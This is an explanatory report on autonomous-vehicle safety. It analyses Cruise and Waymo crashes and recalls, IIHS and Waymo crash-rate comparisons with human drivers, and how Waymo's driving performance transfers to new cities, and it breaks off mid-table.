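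A Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic made her stop in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, carried her on its hood and roof for more than a second, and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

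Until the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car's perception had worked well. It had tracked her as a pedestrian for 35 seconds, and its learned prediction model had correctly forecast that she would be out of its lane in time. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way, not what might happen if they hit each other. Once she was tumbling over the Nissan, the software recognised her only intermittently. It still detected something in the road ahead, and sent a brake command a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

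Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the car had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, and she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact. It concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman replies that it was physically possible for the car to avoid her in the time it had. He also points out that the car had sped up while she was still crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk.

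Exponent's figures support Koopman for a computer driver, because 2.1 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the last useful moment to brake. They support Exponent for a human driver, who would probably have hit her too. Exponent allowed a human two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, a total of at least 3.1 seconds, but the two impacts were only 2.9 seconds apart. A car with faster reactions could have stopped, but only if its software had treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake.

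The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to excuse. The software used the object's last tracked position to work out where it had hit the car. That position was wrong because, just before contact, the lidar sensors used for tracking detected only the woman's raised leg. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a pull-over to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

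The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. The car stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which it treated as a fault. Koopman notes that it could otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

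Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault, so the system had worked as its designers intended. Recognising the woman as a person would not have prevented the dragging, because after a collision the software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. It was wrong about where she was. A person trapped under the car was a new kind of event for this software. Hardly any human driver has practice with it either, but Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would have checked before driving on. People can respond correctly without having experienced this before, because they know that someone who was in front of the car a second ago must still be nearby.

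The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have preferred it to stopping in place because the public had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. He recommends that, after a collision, a car wait for remote assistance before moving. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023.

Cruise's failure to tell regulators clearly about the dragging also contributed to its downfall. By the morning of October 3, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise tried to play the full video in its first briefings for NHTSA and the California DMV, but poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The company also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA and the video it showed to journalists. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

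Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. But Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and it did not interview the regulators. Koopman considers the failure to disclose, more than the crash itself, the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of how badly the technology coped with unfamiliar situations.

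### One towed pickup, two collisions

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the centre turn lane, with the pickup angled into the lane on its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, and no one was injured.

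Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the tow truck. This pickup was being towed backwards, with the wheels that steer it at the rear and turned to one side, which kept it out of line. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch". The company left the report's field for the cause blank. A likely explanation is that the direction a pickup faces usually shows where it is about to go, but in this case it did not.

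If that is right, the mistake resembles the one in Tempe, although the software was different and more than five years newer. Each system detected the object but predicted that it would move as objects of its kind usually do, even though it was visibly moving differently. This was also a new combination of familiar things, in this case a tow truck, a pickup and a turn lane.

The second collision illustrates that two cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers judge an odd sight separately, and one may get it right where the other does not. One strange vehicle can therefore cause several failures in a row until it leaves the road or someone intervenes.

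Waymo began updating the 444 recalled cars on December 20, nine days after the collisions, and finished on January 12. Its filing describes the remedy only as a new software release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars can now handle anything that moves in a direction it is not facing, or only pickups towed at an angle. In the terms of Koopman's calculation, they cannot tell how large a group of surprises the fix removed.

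### A pole and sixteen barriers

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix was driving to pick up a passenger when it pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The pole stood at street level behind yellow lines, with no kerb, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (2024). The collision damaged the car but injured nobody.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

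- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pull-over.
- Nothing else near the pole made the car keep away.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. Without such an estimate, a car would brake for every drifting plastic bag. The sensors had probably detected the pole, and the software rated it as harmless. On most streets this error would have no consequences, because poles stand behind a kerb and the car uses its map to stay on its own side, but in the alley the map did not keep the car away from the pole.

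A system with several layers of defence can fail on something as ordinary as a pole when the four conditions coincide. They are not independent, because one unusual place can supply several of them at once. In an alley, for example, poles stand on the drivable surface, the map is likely to lack a hard edge, and a robotaxi has reason to pull over. If the conditions were independent and each held in one case out of 100, all four would coincide only once in 100 million cases.

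Waymo updated the software in all 672 affected cars within two weeks of the collision. It also added hard edges to its map near poles, but only the software update could help a car avoid a pole that Waymo hadn't marked.

The collisions with gates and chains continued for much longer. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven of them, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more, the last of which happened on December 11, 2024. None of the 16 collisions over those two years caused injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the way the car responded, but doesn't give a count for each cause.

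A chain is thin and hangs with open road visible behind it, so a detector could miss it or take it for something unimportant. That would be the closest any of the five cases comes to a new object. A car that correctly detects a closed gate and drives into it anyway has a different problem. Most of the barriers were probably new instances of a known kind, since gates and chains are common in car parks and on private roads.

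In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA wrote that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The letter covered barriers, parked cars and other obstacles. NHTSA also asked how Waymo's system handles normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as objects on a trailer.

Waymo says it had already identified barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when NHTSA began asking about them. A software release of November 7, 2024, reached the whole fleet by December 26 and "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions. The formal recall followed in May 2025 and covered 1,212 vehicles. In July 2025 a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then moved forward and touched it at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.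 The problem had therefore not gone away completely, though one gentle contact is too little evidence to conclude that the fix failed. Because the car had first stopped for the arm, a failure to detect it is an unlikely explanation.

### Fire and police scenes

Complaints about Cruise's cars in San Francisco began almost as soon as the service started in summer 2022. They included stranded cars, erratic driving and interference with emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Koopman writes that numerous incidents had put the company at odds with the city by the autumn of 2023. In one of them, in August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was injured. The crash came a week after the state had approved an expansion of paid service, and the DMV asked Cruise to cut back its operations.

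The unfamiliar part of a fire scene is again the combination. A fire engine, a hose, a few cones and a person waving are each easy enough to recognise, but when they appear together the normal rules no longer apply. A firefighter's gesture overrides a green light, and a lane that the map shows as open may be closed.

It also removes the usual safe option of stopping, because a car that stops in front of a fire station or in a narrow street can hold up an ambulance. In Cruise's October crash, by contrast, the car should have stayed where it was and left the lane blocked. No fixed rule of "always stop" or "always clear the road" works in both situations, so the car has to detect which one it is in.

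NHTSA's 2024 letter to Waymo listed failure to follow the instructions of police, first responders and crossing guards among the behaviours under investigation. NHTSA's head said in July 2026 that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases, and this applies to the incidents of 2023 as well. One car may seldom meet a fire crew, but a fleet that drives all day in a large city will meet them regularly, and its operator can predict this before the first trip. Many of these failures may be better explained by the companies' poor preparation for something common than by rarity. The published accounts do not show whether a given car missed the emergency vehicle, misjudged what it would do, or recognised it and had no suitable response.

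### Where the software went wrong

The table sets the cases side by side, with the Cruise crash split at the moment of impact.

| Case | Main errors | What was unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Perception (wrong labels), prediction (wrong path) and response (delayed braking) | A combination: a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block |
| Cruise, before the impact | Prediction (no thought of a collision in the next lane), then perception (lost track) | Familiar road users in an unusual sequence |
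| Cruise, after the impact | Perception (wrong position), a map error, and response (the pull-over) | A new kind of event: a person under the car |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Prediction | A combination: a pickup towed backwards and out of line |
| Waymo, utility pole | Perception (low damage score), with no road edge on the map | A familiar object in an unusual place |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Perception or response | Mostly new instances of a known kind; perhaps new objects in the case of some chains |
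| Fire and police scenes | Unclear in most cases | A combination that changes the rules |

The sensors had registered something in the way in the Uber, Cruise and pickup cases, and almost certainly in the case of the pole. The mistakes came in working out what it was, where it was, where it was going or how much it mattered, so better sensors would not have been enough. Small errors grew as one stage passed them to the next. In Tempe, the changes in how the software classified the woman would have been harmless if the prediction software had kept her past positions. Even with the wrong prediction, the crash might have been less deadly if the car had braked at once.

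Driverless cars seem to have had more trouble with new combinations of familiar things than with new objects, but this finding depends partly on how one describes the scenes. Almost any event is a combination of familiar things if one breaks it down far enough. Even a person under a car can be described as a combination of a person, a car and a position.

The cases are also mixed evidence about machine learning. Hand-written rules led the software in Tempe to drop the woman's past positions and Cruise's software to pull over for a side impact. The engineers who wrote those rules had not foreseen the situations in which they failed. A learned model might have performed better or worse. The towed pickup is perhaps the clearest candidate for a failure of learned generalisation, since Waymo's software relied heavily on machine learning, but the company did not specify in its filing which part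 went wrong.

### How these cases became public

These are the failures that someone had reason to investigate. A woman died in Tempe and another was seriously injured in San Francisco. Waymo's minor collisions are on record because they led to recalls. Operators must report certain crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, but the agency learned of the Waymo incidents that didn't involve a crash from public sources, according to the *ODI Resume* (2024) that opened its investigation. A car that drives into a construction zone at night and gets out again may leave no public record.

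The investigation suggests how much the public record can miss. It began in May 2024 with 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. By the time it closed, NHTSA had found 367 reports, including 109 of crashes, one with an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The agency took no further action, citing the recalls over the pole and the barriers, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

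Dramatic events also get more publicity than typical ones. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one, the human driver had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. In the other, the car struck a bent bollard that was leaning into its lane from a bicycle lane. This collision with a familiar object in an unusual position happened six years before the one with the pole in Phoenix, and it attracted far less attention than the fatal crash.

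The list of failures known at the end of 2024 was incomplete, as any such list would be. New situations later led to recalls over stopped school buses (Waymo, 2025), flooded roads (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and closed freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026).

The record contains no successes. When a car meets a pickup being towed at an angle and gives it enough room, nobody files a report. The known cases show that certain failures can happen and how they came about, but not what share of unfamiliar situations the cars got wrong. Crash rates cover all miles driven, but they do not give that share either, because nobody counts how many of those miles contained something new.

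## How safe were driverless cars overall up to 2024?

In the years up to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars crashed about a third as often as people did. This compares the cars' crash rate (crashes per mile) with a human benchmark (the rate at which people crash on comparable roads). A list of failures is not enough for this comparison because it does not show how often the cars crash. Waymo was the only operator for which researchers could make a sizeable comparison.

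### Why disengagement counts were a poor measure

Journalists and bloggers used to look at the number of disengagements instead. A disengagement occurs when the software hands over control to the test driver or the driver decides to take over. California required companies that tested automated cars to report every one. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, counted 5,326 disengagements between September 2014 and January 2017, but only 26 accidents up to March 2017.

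The number of takeovers depends heavily on the person in the driver's seat. Earlier research summarised by Favarò and colleagues found that drivers who distrusted the car were more likely to take over, and that reaction times lengthened with miles driven, which suggests that trust grew. A falling count can therefore mean better software or more relaxed drivers. A cautious takeover on an empty street also counts the same as one that prevents a collision, so a company that wants a low count has a reason to discourage cautious takeovers.

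Disengagement counts also leave out many crashes. In 16 of the 26 accidents, the software was still driving at the moment of impact. In most of the 26, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Once a company removes the driver, there are no driver takeovers to count.

Crash rates from supervised testing are not much more helpful, because they reflect the combined performance of the software and the safety driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which compares early crash rates in San Francisco, reports that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers.

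### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The main evidence for this period is the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. They started with the 1,692 crash reports that operators sent to NHTSA between mid-2021, when reporting became mandatory, and the end of 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors filed a second report for each Cruise incident, and the contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers did the same for Waymo incidents. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

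The researchers then removed 88 incidents that did not happen on a public road, 107 in which a human was driving, and 76 that they did not consider crashes, such as running over small debris. Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups, so the total removed was 239. They also removed two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

These 736 incidents were still not comparable with human drivers' crashes. Operators had to report any contact at all, but more than half of all crashes in the United States, and about a third of those with injuries, are not reported to the police. The researchers read the operator's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They always counted an incident as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not just because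 someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

At least two of the three researchers had to agree on how to classify an incident, and all three discussed those without agreement. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 "maybe" reportable, and counted both groups, 159 in all. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement elsewhere in the reports. They found such signs in 68 percent of the "yes" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest, so their judgements were at least consistent with the pattern of police involvement.

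Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of the 159 crashes, Cruise's in 50, those of Zoox (another robotaxi developer) in 10, and other companies' in 10. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes of the same kind, 38 of them in 2023, but the study has no crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate one. The result therefore covers only Waymo and leaves out Cruise, which had the worst known failure of the period.

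### What the comparison found

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both figures exclude freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
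| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68 percent lower (60 to 75) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81 percent lower (68 to 89) |
| Single-vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85 percent lower (60 to 94) |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91 percent lower (63 to 98) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40 percent lower (65 lower to 3 higher) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19 percent higher (62 lower to 269 higher) |

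The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. The figure for cyclists is based on only three crashes, so the true value could be much higher or lower. The injury row excludes seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity, but even if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's rate would be 0.42, still well below the human rate.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars did best at not running into things. Their advantage was smaller for being hit from behind, which a car can only partly prevent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across all the operators that report to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang compared the mix of crash types without using mileage, so this result can't be used to tell how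 often any company's cars crashed.

### Four cities

The average covers four cities with very different amounts of evidence. Teoh and colleagues do not give intervals for individual cities, but the crash counts allow rough estimates of them if crashes are independent random events.

| City | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate compared with humans' | Approximate 95 percent interval |
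|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | 76 percent lower | 66 to 84 percent lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 71 percent lower | 37 to 89 percent lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 35 percent lower | 4 to 58 percent lower |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 4 percent higher | 87 percent lower to 3.7 times as high |

The Austin data add almost nothing to the evidence on overall safety. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out how small the sample was there. With one fewer crash, the driverless cars' crash rate in Austin would have been 48 percent below the human rate.

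The Phoenix figures may slightly overstate Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so Arizona's police records probably include more of the minor crashes involving human drivers. But Waymo's rate of injury crashes in Phoenix, which does not depend on a damage threshold, was also about 82 percent below the human rate.

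Waymo still had fewer crashes than human drivers after adjusting for the mix of cities. The human average of 4.06 gives most weight to Los Angeles and Phoenix, where people drove the most miles. If each city's human rate is weighted by Waymo's mileage instead, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over the same distance. Waymo had 64, or 67 percent fewer.

### Why San Francisco looks weak in one study and strong in another

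Waymo publishes its own comparison, using crash reports from the same NHTSA database. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the version with data to the end of 2024. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 78 crashes serious enough to set off an airbag across 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. Its own cars had 13, or 83 percent fewer.

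By June 2026 the comparison covered 271.3 million miles in five cities, now including Atlanta. Airbag crashes and crashes with any reported injury were both 82 percent below the human benchmark. The reduction in airbag crashes was almost the same as in the earlier comparison, which covered about a sixth of the distance. There were about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate.

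In San Francisco, however, the two analyses seem to disagree:

| San Francisco, crashes per million miles | Waymo | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes, to 2024 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35 percent lower |
| IIHS, injury crashes, to 2024 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76 percent lower |
| Waymo, airbag crashes, to June 2026 | 0.32 | 1.93 | 84 percent lower |
| Waymo, any reported injury, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 percent lower |

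Much of the gap comes from which crashes are counted. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35 percent lower for all crashes and 76 percent lower for injury crashes. Its cars had a fair number of minor collisions there, but few that hurt anyone.

The rest comes mainly from the benchmark. IIHS's human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate, while Waymo uses records from the counties it serves. Waymo also weights the benchmark by where its cars drive. Suppose people crash 8 times per million miles in the dense centre of a county and twice per million in the quieter parts. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, they average 3.5 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 6.5, which is what people would average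 if they drove in the same places.

For injuries, Waymo also raises the police figure by nearly half, because about 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. IIHS instead discarded the Waymo crashes that people would not have reported. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 between the two human injury rates, 1.28 and 6.71. Most of the remaining factor of about 3.6 presumably comes from the area and the weighting.

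A benchmark from the streets where the cars drive is better in principle, so IIHS's 35 percent is probably too low. The recorded human mileage for the San Francisco area also jumped by more than a quarter in 2024, possibly because of an error, which lowers the human crash rate. But each adjustment requires a choice, and the company being assessed made those choices. The airbag row is a useful compromise because it uses the local weighting but doesn't correct for unreported crashes.

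### How well the result stands up

*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected the main objections six months before the IIHS study came out. Henry Liu, head of the University of Michigan's transport research centre Mcity, told Zipper that he had not seen an "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the crash reports, and that the team at Understanding AI regularly checks how Waymo classifies them and has occasionally found errors.

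IIHS judged the crashes for itself but had to take the mileage from Waymo, so its work answers the objection about crashes better than the one about miles. But Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven fewer than 16 million miles instead of 50 million. An exaggeration of that size is hard to believe, especially as Waymo has also had to report driverless miles to a California regulator.

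The researchers' judgement in coding the reports has a larger effect on the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the cleaned data. Counting all of them would put Waymo's rate 83 percent above the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear "yes" cases would put it 88 percent below. Neither extreme is a fair comparison. Jang had a language model classify the same kind of reports using written rules, and the model rated 26.8 percent as possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6 percent. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would still be about 61 percent below the human rate. For the two rates to be equal, IIHS would have to have wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents it set aside.

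Operators write the descriptions themselves, and Jang found that they often leave out information. In 7.5 percent of the crashes with an injury, the model rated the crash as not reportable because the description never mentioned the injury, although another field in the report did. IIHS reduced this risk by checking the airbag field separately. Towing can make a crash look worse than it was, because companies often tow a car that cannot continue on its own even if the damage is slight. Across all operators, Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

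### Slow streets, empty cars and old cars

Liu also objected that it was unfair to compare Waymo's cars, which had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, with human driving in general. IIHS and Waymo both exclude freeways from the human figures, so freeways do not distort the comparison. But the study contains no evidence about how Waymo would have done on freeways and interstates, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in these areas happened.

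Part of Liu's objection still applies when freeways are excluded. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where human drivers had 20 percent of theirs. This suggests that Waymo used slower streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. IIHS could not correct for this difference because it had no mileage data by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by location should partly correct for it.

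Koopman raised the problem of empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with no one in it. The share of crashes that injure someone is lower for driverless cars than for human drivers, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference. If crashes of Waymo's empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes of its occupied cars, and all crashes of unknown severity count as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's injury rate would be about 66 percent below the human rate instead of 75 percent. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that the reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

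The human benchmark includes old cars without modern safety equipment, but limiting it to newer cars only slightly reduces Waymo's advantage. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. For property damage claims, the reductions were 88 and 86 percent.

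The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This makes it suitable for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly.

Finally, the software kept changing, so Koopman would "reset the odometer" after each major update. The pooled record cannot rule out a bad release, but the advantage persisted through several years of updates. This is some evidence about Waymo's process for approving new software as well as about any one version.

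### Too few miles to judge deaths

The IIHS data include no deaths in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time. RAND calculated that even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

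Two fatal crashes followed in 2025. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes the first, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 mph ran into a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and pushed one of them into an empty Waymo. In the second, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, and another car then struck and killed him.

Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025 and been in two fatal crashes, which Matthew Raifman calculated as one per 64 million miles. Human-driven vehicles are in a fatal crash slightly more often, about once every 56 million miles, according to The Argument. Zipper compared Waymo's figure with a human average of one death per 80 million miles, but that average counts deaths, not how often each vehicle is in a fatal crash. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200,000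 miles of driving, but each car has been in a fatal crash after 100,000 miles.

Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths over the same distance. With so few fatal crashes, one more could reverse any of these comparisons, and Koopman estimates that a clear answer will take about 2 billion miles of driving. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but there is not yet enough data on deaths to confirm it.

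### A low average and the unfamiliar

Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence that its cars drove more safely than the average human on the streets they used. Waymo also argues that the rate could not be so low if its cars handled challenging situations badly, because they regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights. This argument is convincing for common dangers but much weaker for rare ones, because a car can handle those very badly without raising the overall crash rate much.

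Waymo's overall crash rate alone cannot rule out a much higher rate in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that 0.03 percent of its 50 million miles contained something unfamiliar, the share that reviewers kept as challenging in the WOD-E2E study. That would be 15,000 miles. If the cars crashed once every 1,000 miles there, about 250 times the average human rate, they would have had 15 crashes. With 49 more on all the other miles, the total would still be 64, and the overall rate still 68 percent below the human one. The real share of unfamiliar miles and the crash rate on them are unknown.

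People also have many crashes in ordinary traffic. IIHS president David Harkey mentions drivers who are impaired, drowsy or briefly inattentive. A car that always watches the road can avoid many of those crashes without generalising to anything new. Waymo's advantages are largest where constant attention would help most. Up to June 2026, it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark.

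Liu estimates that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated cars crash or disengage are routine for humans. This fits the idea that a scene can be ordinary for people but unfamiliar to the software. But a car hit from behind while waiting at a red light is also in a routine situation, so the estimate does not show how many crashes resulted from the software's mistakes.

Crash rates leave out the many mistakes that don't lead to a crash. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and jammed major intersections. A car that blocks a fire engine or drives past a stopped school bus also adds nothing to the crash rate unless there is a collision.

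IIHS also excluded collisions in car parks and on other private property, and did not count contact with a parking gate arm as a crash, so its data probably omit some of Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains. These exclusions make the comparison with human drivers fairer, because police records omit most minor and private-property collisions too, but they remove some of the clearest examples of software misjudging what was in front of the car.

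## Does skill learned in one place carry over to another?

By August 2026 Waymo had taken its cars from Phoenix to more than a dozen other metropolitan areas. A new city changes the streets, the drivers, the weather and some of the rules all at once, so driving well there is some evidence that a car's skill generalises. It is weaker evidence than driving well on arrival would be, because Waymo prepares each area for months before the first driverless ride.

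### How Waymo enters a new city

Detroit is a recent example. According to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026), Waymo's cars had been in the area since November 2025. Waymo mapped the streets where it planned to operate and configured the software for local lighting and traffic safety. The software then drove for months with a human monitor on board. In October 2026 the company removed the monitors, but only its own employees could ride, and the cars were limited to downtown and some nearby neighbourhoods. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, expects the service to open to everyone early in 2027.

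Waymo says its staff drive the cars by hand at first on early visits to a new region. Once the software is driving, specialists on board report local peculiarities to the engineers. The engineers also run the software in a virtual replica of the region to measure how well it generalises. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) adds that the company compares the driving in each new city with a "proven baseline" and refines the software "as needed".

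Public service then starts small. In Denver, driverless operation began about ten months after Waymo arrived (Metzger, *No-mo drivers*, 2026). Employees had been riding for more than a month when The Colorado Sun (2026) tried a car in August, and public rides began on September 1 (Blyn, 2026). The first service area covered about 60 square miles and excluded the airport. The reporter for KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) lived outside the area and had to walk 20 minutes to meet a car.

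By the first public ride in Denver, Waymo had a detailed map of the city, months of recordings from its streets and time to correct whatever had gone wrong there. The company also chose the launch date and area, and it would presumably have waited if the tests had gone badly, so a bad public launch was unlikely. A good launch is therefore evidence that skill transfers with preparation. To judge whether it generalises immediately, we would need results from the first supervised trips, before the engineers had changed anything. Tests in Waymo's virtual replica could provide similar evidence, but the company's description of it includes no results.

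Skill that carries over is still useful, even if the cars need some preparation for each new city. If nothing carried over, Waymo would have needed as much driving in each city as it did in Phoenix, and it could not have opened service in several cities in one summer.

### Faster launches, but not much less preparation

Waymo began carrying selected riders in the suburbs east of Phoenix in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, according to Waymo (2022). Waymo's *Cities, freeways, airports* attributes the speed of its next move, to San Francisco, to experience in Phoenix. It also says that experience on San Francisco's dense streets carried over to downtown Phoenix, and mentions tests in 13 states. Driverless rides for employees began in Atlanta in January 2025, according to The Robot Report (2025). In November 2025 Waymo announced driverless operation in five more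 cities within weeks, and in the summer of 2026 it added four in about a month.

The gap between launches has clearly shrunk from years to weeks. The preparation for each city has not shrunk in the same way:

| City | Preparation began | Driverless operation began | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | about 2021, when Waymo expanded testing with a new generation of cars | March 2022 | about 12 |
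| Las Vegas and San Diego | 2025 | summer 2026 | up to 18 |
| Denver | September 2025 | July 2026 | about 10 |
| Detroit | November 2025 | October 2026 | about 11 |

Most of the acceleration therefore seems to come from preparing many cities in parallel, which takes money and staff as well as better software. The comparison is rough, because Denver and Detroit have hard winters and both got a new type of vehicle. Permits, depots and charging also take time, and a company may have commercial reasons to wait, so preparation could have taken just as long even if the driving software needed much less work.

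Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion team, told the New York Times in August 2026 that software developed in one place increasingly works in the next without retraining for each location, according to The Star. Nine months earlier, Waymo had written that local differences were "becoming fewer with every city". Neither statement comes with figures, such as how many local problems the engineers found in each city or how often they had to retrain a model.

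Even if the network needs no retraining for a new city, the car may still depend on local knowledge, because some of that knowledge, such as the location of San Francisco's Safety Zones, is in the map, which changes from city to city.

### Crash rates in Austin and Atlanta

The best measured evidence for transfer comes from the two newest cities in Waymo's safety data. Waymo gives the rate of crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, up to June 2026:

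| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
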